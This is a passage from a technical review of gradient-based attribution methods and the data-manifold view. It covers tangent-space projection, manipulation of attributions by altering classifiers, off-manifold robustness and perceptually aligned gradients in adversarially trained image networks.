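The training data do not fix a network's output off the manifold, which is how the previous section explained that a decision boundary can come close to the data. This affects attributions more directly, because a gradient attribution consists of derivatives in all D input directions, while data on a d-dimensional manifold constrain only the d derivatives along it. Anders and colleagues argue that common attribution methods depend mainly on the other D − d.

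### A redundant input

Suppose a model has two inputs and the second is always 0.4 times the first, for example because two sensors measure the same quantity on different scales. All data then lie on the line x₂ = 0.4x₁. A linear model with weights (1, 0) outputs x₁. A linear model with weights (0, 2.5) outputs 2.5x₂, which equals x₁ on this line. The two models therefore have the same output for every data point and the same training and test error. But the gradient attribution gives all the credit to the first input in one model and to the second input in the other.

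The direction (0.4, −1) is normal to the line, because 0.4x₁ − x₂ is zero for all the data. Adding any multiple of it to the weights therefore leaves the predictions on the data unchanged. For example, adding 1,000 times this direction to the weights (1, 0) gives (401, −1000). The new gradient is more than a thousand times as long as the original, and it suggests that the second input strongly lowers the output.

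With D inputs and a flat d-dimensional manifold there are D − d such directions, and one can choose the multiple separately for each.

### The extension lemma

On a curved manifold the normal direction changes from point to point, so adding a fixed vector no longer works. The added function must instead be zero on the manifold but have a nonzero gradient there. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, ‖x‖² − 1 is such a function. The models x₁ and x₁ + 50(‖x‖² − 1) agree on the whole circle, but at (0, 1) their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). The tangent direction at that point is horizontal, so the gradients differ only in their normal parts.

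Let S be any smooth manifold in the input space that is closed as a set, let f be any smooth function on S, and let v be a normal vector at each point of S that varies smoothly. Anders and colleagues prove that some smooth function F on the whole input space equals f on S and has a gradient there whose tangent part is determined by f and whose normal part is v.

The proof first works near a single point p of S. It uses coordinates that flatten the manifold. The d coordinates in y run along S, the D − d coordinates in z lead away from it, and S is the set where z = 0. The proof then defines

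$$F_p(y,z)=f(y)+v(y)^\top z$$

On S the second term is zero, so F_p equals f. The derivative of F_p with respect to a normal coordinate zᵢ is vᵢ, as required.

It remains to join these local functions together. One can always find smooth weights ψ_p that are zero outside the patch around p and add up to 1 near S. Let F be the sum of all ψ_pF_p. On S every F_p equals f, so F does too. For a normal coordinate, the product rule gives

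$$\partial_iF=\sum_p(\partial_i\psi_p)\,F_p+\sum_p\psi_p\,\partial_iF_p=f\,\partial_i\Big(\sum_p\psi_p\Big)+v_i\sum_p\psi_p=v_i$$

The first term vanishes because the weights add up to a constant. The same calculation for a tangent coordinate gives the derivative of f. Anders and colleagues found no earlier statement of this lemma, but they suspect it is obvious to differential geometers, who rarely need it.

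### How close an attribution can come to a chosen target

Now let g be a trained model and h any target attribution, such as a picture that has nothing to do with the input. By the lemma there is a model g̃ that equals g on the whole manifold and whose gradient has the same normal part as h. With P again the projection onto the tangent space, the remaining error is

$$\nabla\tilde g-h=P(\nabla g-h)$$

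Anders and colleagues scale attributions so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the relative importance of the inputs unchanged. In coordinates that run along the tangent and normal directions, each of the d tangent components of the error is then at most 1, and the D − d normal ones are zero. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared components divided by D, so

$$\text{MSE}(\nabla\tilde g,\,h)\le\frac{d}{D}$$

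They prove the same bound for gradient times input and for one form of relevance propagation. The highest estimate for ImageNet in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* is 43 dimensions, which gives a bound of 43/150,528, or about 0.0003. The highest estimate for MNIST is 13, which gives a bound of 13/784, or about 0.017.

These numbers are weaker than they look, because the scaling limits the target's components along tangent directions, not its pixel values. Suppose making every pixel brighter is a tangent direction, and the target is a picture with every pixel at 0.5. At ImageNet size, the target's component along this direction is 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. Scaling the target so that this component is 0.5 shrinks each pixel value to about 0.0013. The bound of 0.0003 is then far larger than the target's mean square, so it guarantees nothing here.

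How closely the adversary can match a target attribution depends on how much of the target lies in the tangent space. The adversary can make the normal part of the gradient as long as they like, so they can reduce the error, as a share of the target's squared length, to about the share that lies in the tangent space. For a target unrelated to the data, this share is about d/D, and the attribution can match the target almost perfectly. The adversary may be unable to match a target that resembles a natural change to the image.

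The theorem only proves that such models exist, but Anders and colleagues also altered image classifiers so that their attributions changed completely while their outputs stayed nearly the same, including on test images.

### Why this does not yet make one model unstable

The theorem compares two models at the same input, so it implies nothing about attribution robustness, which concerns one model at two nearby inputs. For example, the linear model with weights (401, −1000) has a misleading gradient, but the gradient is the same at every input, so no attack on the input can change it.

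Concluding that undetermined gradients are unstable requires assuming that the undetermined part changes quickly from one input to the next. The lemma allows this, since v can vary arbitrarily fast along the manifold, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a v.

The two-layer networks of the previous section, whose normal weights stay frozen at their random initial values, illustrate the missing assumption. The normal part of their gradient is a sum over the k active neurons, so it changes only when a neuron switches on or off. Suppose a small step within the data subspace switches s neurons. The normal part then changes by a sum of s random vectors, with expected squared length sℓ/(mD), where ℓ is the codimension and m the number of neurons. The normal part itself has expected squared length kℓ/(mD), so the change is about √(s/k) times as long as the normal part, which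 is 10% if s is 1% of k and half if s is a quarter of k.

So frozen noise can make an attribution look random without making it fragile. Fragility depends on the function's curvature, meaning how many neurons a small step switches on or off.

### Projecting the attribution onto the tangent space

Two models that agree on the manifold have the same slope along every curve within it. Their gradients therefore have the same tangent part at every data point, even if their normal parts differ. Anders and colleagues propose using only this tangent part, P∇g, as the attribution. As *Generative Modeling through Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2025) explains, the projected gradient is the gradient of the function restricted to the manifold, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves elsewhere.

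In the example with the redundant input, the weights (1, 0), (0, 2.5) and (401, −1000) all have the projection (0.86, 0.34). Projecting removes the ambiguity but also loses information. If the second sensor broke, the model with weights (1, 0) would work as before and the model with weights (0, 2.5) would fail, but nobody could tell from the projected attribution which model they had.

The projection also depends on units. Take the model with weights (1, 0) at the data point (1, 0.4). Projected gradient times input gives 0.86 of the credit to the first input and 0.14 to the second. If the second input's unit is a tenth the size, its value changes from 0.4 to 4, and the credits become 0.06 and 0.94. Without the projection, gradient times input gives the first input all the credit in both cases. This matters less for images, where all pixels have the same unit.

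In their tests on images, Anders and colleagues compared attributions using a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. The altered networks' unprojected attributions scored about 0.8 when compared with the adversary's target, while classification accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. After projection, the attributions of the original and altered networks looked alike again. Anders and colleagues also considered an adversary who knows about the projection and tries to manipulate the projected attributions. On the FashionMNIST clothing pictures, projected attributions were still considerably more robust than unprojected ones, even when the adversary put more weight on changing them.

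If the projection were exact and the manipulated model agreed exactly with the original on the manifold, their projected gradients would be identical. In practice the networks' outputs differ slightly, and even a slight difference can change the projected gradient substantially. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x₁) to the model in the example changes no output by more than 0.001, but it changes the derivative with respect to x₁ by up to 10, and part of this change lies along the line of data. The projection therefore helps only against models whose difference from the original varies slowly along the manifold.

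If two models share only their labels, their tangent gradients can differ as arbitrarily as their normal ones. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for classifiers with two classes, without assuming a manifold. The proof starts with any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. In each region where the original classifier gives one label, it adds a constant that gives the function the right sign. The resulting classifier gives the same labels as the original everywhere. Since adding a constant doesn't change derivatives, it also keeps the gradients of the unrelated function, except in an arbitrarily thin zone around the decision boundary. The case for projection therefore depends on comparing scores and not only labels.

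### What the projection depends on

Choosing how many directions to keep takes judgement. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues kept 30 because that many reconstructed the images well. Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* range from 7 to 13. If 13 is right, at least 17 of the 30 directions are normal ones that an adversary can still use. Keeping fewer would risk discarding part of what the model learned, especially since a flat plane needs extra directions to fit a curved surface.

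On CIFAR10, the autoencoder method took 48 hours because it required a separate autoencoder for each class and the decoder's derivatives for every image. Anders and colleagues describe estimating the tangent space for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. Fitting planes to neighbouring points takes less computation, but *Generative Modeling through Koopman Spectral Analysis* warns that this method is sensitive to noise.

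Projected attributions also tend to look cleaner. Anders and colleagues expect this because, on their account, the projection removes noise that training never determined. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that, on their generated digits, the tangent part of an attribution had visible structure, while the normal part consisted of scattered positive and negative spots. However, they point out that the tangent part always has structure, even when the projected vector is random. A clean picture is therefore weak evidence that the attribution describes the model.

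Integrated Gradients poses a further problem because most points on its straight path lie off the manifold, where the two models may disagree and there is no tangent space. Anders and colleagues use the projection computed at the image for every point on the path. They report that this makes the attributions more robust, but their proof applies only if the entire path lies on the manifold.

### Successors to tangent projection

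Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, change the integration path instead. They train a variational autoencoder and integrate along the shortest curve between the baseline and the image on the surface it learns. They aim to make attributions resist attacks on the input. On photographs of pets, their attributions after an attack had a structural similarity of 0.87 with the original attributions, compared with 0.43 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But the attacks targeted the ordinary method, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target theirs. The autoencoder may also remove some of the perturbation before the attribution begins.

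Moving the path onto the manifold does not solve the problem of undetermined gradients. In the example with two sensors, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.4) already lies on the manifold. Integrating along it, the weights (1, 0) give the credits (1, 0), the weights (0, 2.5) give (0, 1), and the weights (401, −1000) give (401, −400). The credits always add up to 1, because the total depends only on outputs along the path. How that total is divided between the inputs still depends on the normal part of the gradient, which Zaher and colleagues don't project out.

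*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) addresses the same weakness in Shapley values, which score a feature by how the output changes when the feature joins different subsets of the others. Calculating them often requires evaluating the model on combinations of features that never occur together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list such off-manifold inputs as a common cause of failure in attribution methods. They recommend that every study report the assumptions behind its attributions. For tangent projection, these would include how many directions were kept and how they were estimated.

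Flow models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, offer a newer way to find the tangent space. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) considers the matrix J of derivatives of the finished image with respect to an intermediate step. All finished images lie on the manifold, so every column of J is a tangent direction, and Jᵀ sends the normal part of any gradient to zero. The paper uses this to steer generation, not to compute attributions. Applying Jᵀ to ∇g would not give P∇g directly, since Jᵀ also stretches and mixes the tangent part. But flow models can produce realistic photographs, which the autoencoders in the attribution studies struggled to do.

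*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies tangent projection to the output of a model. If a network predicts an angle as a point on a circle, only movement along the circle changes the angle, so the method discards the part of the output gradient that points towards or away from the centre. The circle is known exactly, so it does not have to be estimated, but the method does not address the undetermined directions in the input.

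### Comparing separately trained networks

If the normal part of the gradient is leftover noise, it should differ between networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) uses this expected difference to filter attributions without estimating a tangent space. The paper studies two text classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for detecting malicious PowerShell scripts.

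Melamed and Caruana's theory starts from the two-layer networks with frozen normal weights. The normal gradients of two such networks are independent random vectors in ℓ dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√ℓ. This is about 0.04 for the previous section's example of MNIST-sized data in a 32-dimensional subspace, where the codimension ℓ is 752. They state this as a bound with an exponentially small probability of failure. That probability is too low, because the proof divides by m² when output weights of ±1/√m give a divisor of only m, but the typical cosine doesn't depend on this step.

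They also expect normal gradients to be long. Two data points are typically about √D apart, so if their outputs differ by about 1, the average slope between them is about 1/√D. For MNIST-sized inputs this is 0.036, while the normal gradient in the same example has a length of about 0.69. The comparison is somewhat unfair because 0.036 is the slope in one tangent direction, while 0.69 is the combined length of all the normal components.

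Their method represents each word as a list of numbers (64 for the film reviews) and computes a separate gradient for each word. It discards words whose gradient is longer than a threshold. It then ranks the remaining words by how closely their gradients agree, on average, with those from other networks trained from different starting weights, and returns the top ten.

On a negative film review, the words with the longest gradients were neutral, while the new method highlighted phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". On a malicious script, routine network settings had the longest gradients, while the new method highlighted commands that download and run content. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, also highlighted mostly neutral words. But Melamed and Caruana present only one example from each data set and judge the results by eye, and the words that seem right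 to a person may not be the ones the classifier used.

The theory also fits the classifiers poorly. The review classifier follows a public design for an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word with the same weights each time. Updates to its first layer combine the vectors of individual words, and a large vocabulary could easily span all 64 dimensions and leave no frozen directions. The method also has a conceptual problem, because it will tend to drop a word that affects only one network's prediction. That network's gradient for the word will agree poorly with the other networks' gradients, even though the word explains its prediction.

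Other studies confirm that retrained networks often have different attributions. On a data set of German credit applications, Black and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. Averaging several models into an ensemble roughly doubled agreement on the study's main measures. But this disagreement need not come from the normal directions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% in the predictions of similarly accurate models, and models with different predictions can be expected to differ in their tangent gradients too.

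Evidence about the starting weights is mixed. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) found that attributions depended more on the starting weights than on the training samples in networks trained on molecular data from corals under heat stress. When only the random seed changed, the features with the highest gradient scores overlapped no more than random selections would, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06. When the starting weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, the index was between 0.13 and 0.30.

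*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) came to the opposite conclusion on images that combine a handwritten digit with an uninformative patch. Standard networks often had large gradients on the patch. The paper tested whether randomness left over from the starting weights caused them, and found that the starting weights had little influence on the gradients after training. The amount of data may explain the difference. Thirteen samples span at most thirteen directions, so nearly all of a network's first-layer weights can stay where they started, while thousands of digits leave far fewer directions untouched.

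## The view that robust models have gradients that follow the manifold

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks on its predictions, also changes what its gradients look like. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plots the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, but those of adversarially trained networks traced edges and other visible features of the image, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling.

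They also followed the gradient much further than an attacker normally would. On ImageNet they allowed a total change of length 40, compared with 1 during adversarial training. With ordinary networks the result was a noisy version of the original image, but with robust networks it often looked like a picture of another class. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already described a similar effect in networks trained with a gradient penalty, whose adversarial examples fooled people as well as the networks.

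Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomised smoothing, which involves no adversary. They took an ImageNet network trained on noisy photographs, averaged its gradient over 20 noisy copies of an image, and used this average to change the image towards a chosen class. The resulting images resembled the class, though the one for "solar dish" showed several overlapping dishes. The images tended to show one coherent object when the noise was strong and scattered fragments when it was weak. Some of this may come from averaging the gradients, which SmoothGrad also does to make attributions less noisy.

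Tsipras and colleagues suggest that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them comes to rely on the features people use. This doesn't explain why the gradient should look like part of an object. For smoothing, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) differentiates the loss with respect to the noise level to derive what it calls a gradient alignment objective, without using a manifold. The most studied explanation is that robust training leaves the gradient mostly in the tangent directions of the data manifold.

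### An early test with an autoencoder

Kim, Seo and Jeon proposed this explanation in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They passed adversarial examples through an autoencoder and measured how far each one was from its reconstruction. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to their reconstructions than those for ordinary networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

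One would expect this if the gradient had become more tangent to the manifold, but it is indirect evidence. The distance includes the autoencoder's error on the original image, which can be much larger than the adversarial perturbation. An autoencoder may also reproduce smooth changes better than noisy ones, whether or not they lie along the manifold.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the cleaner gradients were better attributions. They replaced the most highly attributed pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant value, retrained a network on the altered images and measured how much its accuracy fell. Better attributions should lead to a larger drop. Networks trained against stronger attacks generally had better attributions by this test, but they were also less accurate.

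### Measuring the gradient against the tangent space

Bordt and colleagues measured alignment directly, with the ratio ‖PE‖/‖E‖ introduced earlier. They used five data sets: handwritten digits, a larger set of handwritten characters, CIFAR10, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The plain gradient had a higher mean ratio than a random vector on all five. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients improved on the plain gradient on every data set. SmoothGrad did too, except perhaps on MNIST32, where the paper is inconsistent.

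Gradient times input had the highest ratio on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, while SmoothGrad had the highest on the handwritten characters and both medical data sets. The dimensions of the problem seem to affect the ratios. Enlarging the MNIST32 digits to 256 × 256 pixels left the shape of the manifold the same but reduced the random baseline from 0.1 to 0.012. The ratios of all the methods fell, and SmoothGrad gained a clear advantage over the plain gradient.

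Bordt and colleagues hypothesize that attributions with a higher ratio are more structured and explanatory, or, in the wording of a 2023 version of the paper, more perceptually aligned. They asked people who had been told nothing about attributions or manifolds to compare pairs of attributions.

| Comparison | Choices for the more tangent image | Choices for the other | Mean ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
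| Tangent part or normal part, MNIST32 | 580 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Two attributions of the same digit, MNIST32 | 315 | 143 | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Gradient times input or gradient, CIFAR10 | 217 | 36 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The first result is unsurprising, because even a random vector has structure after projection onto the tangent space. In the CIFAR10 comparison, participants chose the attribution that better highlighted the object, and multiplying by the input copies the image's own outlines into the attribution. In the second comparison, which is the fairest, participants preferred the more tangent attribution by about two to one, although the ratios differed only slightly.

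Adversarial training had a much larger effect than the choice of attribution method. On MNIST32 it raised the gradient's mean ratio from 0.31 to 0.68, and the ratio rose on the three other data sets too. If every image had the mean ratio, the tangent share of the squared length would have grown from about 10% to 46%, though only 10 of the 1,024 directions are tangent. Per direction, the adversarially trained network would be about 9 times as sensitive along the manifold as away from it, compared with about 3 times for the ordinary network. But the normal part of the gradient would still be slightly longer than the tangent part.

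Bordt and colleagues also measured the ratio during training. It started at the random baseline, rose quickly in the first steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. The noise left over from the starting weights doesn't grow, so it can't explain the decline by itself. Either the tangent part shrank or training added to the normal part, as it does in the dimpled manifold model.

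### Accurate classifiers with misaligned gradients

Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can generalise well without having gradients aligned with the data manifold. Their data lie on a closed curve along the edges of a cube, with half its length parallel to the first coordinate axis and half perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of x₁, and they remove the points where x₁ is almost zero.

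For this problem they work out the two-layer network with the largest margin, which earlier theory connects to the training of very wide networks. On the data, the network's output depends only on x₁, and it makes no errors. Its gradient points along the first axis at every data point, so the gradient is tangent to one half of the curve and normal to the other. With a small change to the construction that smooths the corners, tangent and normal gradients each have a probability above 0.49. A simulation with a trained two-layer network illustrates the result.

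The example also fits poorly with the hypothesis it accompanies. Only the first coordinate determines the label, so a gradient that points only along that coordinate is a correct attribution everywhere, including where it is normal to the curve. The classifier isn't fragile either, because its decision boundary, x₁ = 0, lies midway between the classes. A sensible classifier may have no gradient component tangent to the manifold where moving along the manifold doesn't change the label.

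### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the most complete version of the manifold explanation. It starts with two definitions. Let u be random noise, normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction, and let (I − P)u be its normal part. A model f is ρ₁-off-manifold robust at x if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+(I-P)u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho_1$$

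It has ρ₂-on-manifold aligned gradients if

$$\frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2$$

The second quantity is one minus the square of the ratio that Bordt and colleagues measured. Theorem 1 states that the two definitions are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, as σ goes to zero.

The proof uses the first-order approximation f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f·u. Since the coordinates of u are independent with variance σ², the expected value of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². For the normal part of the noise, the same calculation gives σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖². The σ² factors cancel in the first definition, leaving the second.

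For the linear model with gradient (−2, 11) from the first section, the squared lengths are 100 for the normal part and 125 for the whole gradient, so both quantities are 0.8. The theorem is an identity that holds for any model, however it was trained. A gradient is tangent exactly when tiny normal perturbations have no effect. The theorem doesn't explain why robust models would have this property. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which chooses its networks based on this account, describes off-manifold robustness as forcing gradients into the tangent directions, but the two are the same fact, so one can't cause the other.

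The equivalence can fail for larger noise, because the function may curve or the noise may reach another part of the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the second problem to be mild.

Srinivas and colleagues interpret the first definition to mean that a model is more robust off the manifold than on it. This requires ρ₁ to be below one half, which is hard to meet in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with 128 tangent directions a gradient in a random direction has a ρ of about 0.96. Even the adversarially trained MNIST32 network, whose ratio is 0.68, has a ρ of about 0.54.

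### The signal manifold

A gradient can be tangent to the data manifold without being informative. In a data set of cats and dogs against varied backgrounds, changing the background moves an image along the manifold, but the background is unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each image into a signal and a distractor. They look for the mask m(x) that marks the fewest pixels while leaving the remaining pixels statistically independent of the label. The marked pixels are the signal, and the rest are the distractor. The signal manifold is the manifold on which the signal parts of the images lie.

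Theorem 2 states that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. Such a classifier knows the distribution p(x | y) of every class and computes the exact probability of each label. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$$

The proof assumes that every gradient on the right is tangent to the data manifold, so the left side is tangent too. If the distractor pixels' part of the gradient is the same vector d(x) for every class, their part of the right side becomes d(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x)d(x), which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

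Both steps need stronger assumptions than the theorem states. The class densities are defined only on the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues add noise to extend them to the surrounding space. The gradients of the extended densities have normal components, because density falls with distance from the manifold. If it falls in the same way for every class, these components cancel in the formula and the theorem still holds. But the classes may lie on separate pieces of manifold, as *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* found for images. If one class lies evenly along the line x₂ = 0 and the other along the line x₂ = 1, only x₂ distinguishes them, so the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is normal to both lines at every point. The gradient at the most robust boundary, x₂ = 0.5, is also normal to both lines.

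The second step fails if the background helps the classifier interpret the object. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the brightness b of the scene be independent of y. The background pixel is x₂ = b, and the object pixel is x₁ = y + b plus noise with small variance s². Since x₂ is independent of the label, it is the distractor. But the log-odds of the two labels are 2(x₁ − x₂)/s², because the best classifier subtracts the brightness of the scene. The gradient is proportional to (1, −1), which gives the distractor as much weight as the signal. The theorem also requires the distractor to be independent of the signal given the label.

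The decomposition can also be trivial. Srinivas and colleagues point out that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, and neither do data sets with many diverse classes, where the background is often a clue to the label. The signal manifold is then the same as the data manifold, so one can't expect even an optimal classifier's gradient to pick out a few important pixels.

They propose two hypotheses but do not prove them. The first is that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. The second is that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

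### Why robust training might flatten the normal directions

The second hypothesis is puzzling at first, because robust training treats all directions alike. A gradient-norm penalty, for instance, depends only on the gradient's length. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the preference for tangent gradients comes from combining the penalty with the ordinary loss ℓ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the combined objective at each data point is

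$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|P\nabla f(x)\|^2+\lambda\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss depends on how f varies along the manifold, so shrinking the tangent part of the gradient makes it harder to fit the labels. Nothing opposes the penalty on the normal part, because the loss doesn't depend on f away from the data.

In the linear example, the model with weights (−2, 11) has a penalty of 125λ. Changing the weights to (4, 3) reduces the penalty to 25λ without changing any output on the line of data. Reducing it further would change those outputs. For example, halving the weights to (2, 1.5) lowers the penalty to 6.25λ but also halves every output.

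The argument assumes that the network can change its normal gradient without affecting its outputs on the manifold. The extension lemma of Anders and colleagues shows that there is always a smooth function with the changed gradient and the same outputs, but a particular network may not be able to make this change. In the dimpled manifold model, for example, flattening the steep normal slope would make the labels harder to fit, so there would be a tradeoff between the loss and the penalty in the normal directions too. How strong this tradeoff is in real networks is an empirical question.

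Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge another gap. The argument concerns the data manifold, while the hypothesis concerns the signal manifold, and the two may differ.

They also argue from linear models. If the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, weight decay removes the component of the weights normal to the subspace, as it does in the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues. This argument doesn't extend to curved manifolds. They add that a coordinate uncorrelated with the label must get zero weight, but this is false in the example with the bright background.

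### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the second hypothesis on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained it with gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code to obtain the tangent space at each image. They then perturbed the images by a fixed length in either a random tangent or a random normal direction, and recorded how much the network's output changed.

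With little or no robust training, normal perturbations changed the output more than tangent ones. As robust training got stronger, the effect of normal perturbations fell steadily, while that of tangent perturbations stayed about the same. The tangent effect fell only at high strengths, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. All three training methods followed this pattern, which fits well with the prediction, drawn from the combined objective, that robustness along the manifold would reduce accuracy.

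However, the experiment doesn't measure ρ₁. For short perturbations of length δ, the mean squared change in a single output is δ²‖P∇f‖²/d in a random tangent direction and δ²‖(I − P)∇f‖²/(D − d) in a random normal direction. The two are equal when the gradient is as aligned with the tangent space as a random vector would be, which on CIFAR-10 means a ρ of 0.96. So when the normal curve falls below the tangent curve, the gradient is more aligned with the tangent space than a random vector would be, but its normal part may still be much longer than its tangent part.

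By the same reasoning, the gradients of the ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 were less tangent than chance. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' measurements of attacks on that data set, but not with Bordt and colleagues, who found a mean ratio of 0.27, above a baseline of about 0.2. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Bordt and colleagues trained and tested on images reconstructed by their autoencoder. Reconstruction removes the fine detail that real photographs have outside the estimated tangent directions, and a classifier trained on real photographs may use that detail.

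From these results, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Weakly robust models are accurate but still sensitive to normal perturbations, and their gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned models are accurate and more robust off the manifold than on it, and they have perceptually aligned gradients.
- Excessively robust models have also become insensitive along the manifold, so they are inaccurate, and their gradients look less like images again.

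They recommend that robust training aim for no more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and they criticise benchmarks that don't separate tangent from normal perturbations. But a Bayes-optimal classifier can be very easy to attack. Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time, but an adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label makes it wrong just as often.

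A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. But Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The attack shifts inputs along directions in which the data vary, so robustness in the normal directions does not protect against it. In a problem like this, a limit set by the Bayes-optimal classifier would rule out the model most people would want.

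### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment by comparing each network's gradient with the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the data, ∇ log p(x), and points towards more typical images. They used the score in place of the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier because nobody has such a classifier for photographs. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, provides an estimate of the score. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the estimate is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².

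They compared the score with the network's gradient using LPIPS, which measures the similarity of two images by comparing how the network AlexNet responds to them. On CIFAR-10, for all three methods, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate strength, then declined. It also rose with adversarial training on ImageNet and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Of these two datasets, they trained excessively robust networks only on the reduced pictures, where both similarity and accuracy eventually fell.

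The score is a doubtful substitute because a gradient that resembles it isn't necessarily tangent to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues had shown that, slightly off the manifold, the score can consist mainly of a component normal to the manifold that points back towards the data. This component can cancel between classes in the formula for the Bayes-optimal gradient, but nothing cancels it in a single score.

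The main CIFAR-10 results also depend on something that the network's predictions don't determine. They compare the score from a diffusion model that ignores labels with the sum of the gradients of all the logits, the class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change this sum completely. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with a diffusion model that uses labels and the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone. The results looked similar, but adding a common function changes that gradient as well.

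LPIPS was developed for comparing ordinary images, and nobody in this study rated the gradients. The example gradients that Srinivas and colleagues print do become recognisable in the middle regime. They list as limitations the lack of a better proxy and of a rigorous explanation for why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

The correlation between off-manifold robustness and perceptual alignment also comes from varying only the strength of robust training, which could affect each separately. Perceptual alignment may even cause robustness rather than the reverse, since Ganz and colleagues (2023) found that training for perceptual alignment can increase robustness.

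### Gradients that highlight the wrong part of an image

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. If gradients mark the important pixels, the first network should be more accurate. This test doesn't require a score or a tangent space. Adversarially trained models passed it consistently on four image data sets. Ordinary models passed in some cases, such as two-hidden-layer networks on images of house numbers, but could fail badly in others.

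Their images, in which a digit appears either above or below an uninformative patch, suggest why. When the digit was at the bottom, the gradient of an ordinary network also highlighted the top, because other images have their digit there. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

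Feature leakage produces normal gradients that leftover noise doesn't account for. The patch always looks the same, so changing its pixels leads off the manifold. But when a digit is in the patch's place, changes to the same pixels run along the manifold, and the network has to be sensitive to them. If it uses the same weights for both kinds of image, making it less sensitive to the patch also makes it less sensitive to the digit. The loss then counteracts the penalty in a normal direction, contrary to the argument of Srinivas and colleagues. Adversarial training still removed the leakage, so in these networks the effect was too weak to prevent its removal.

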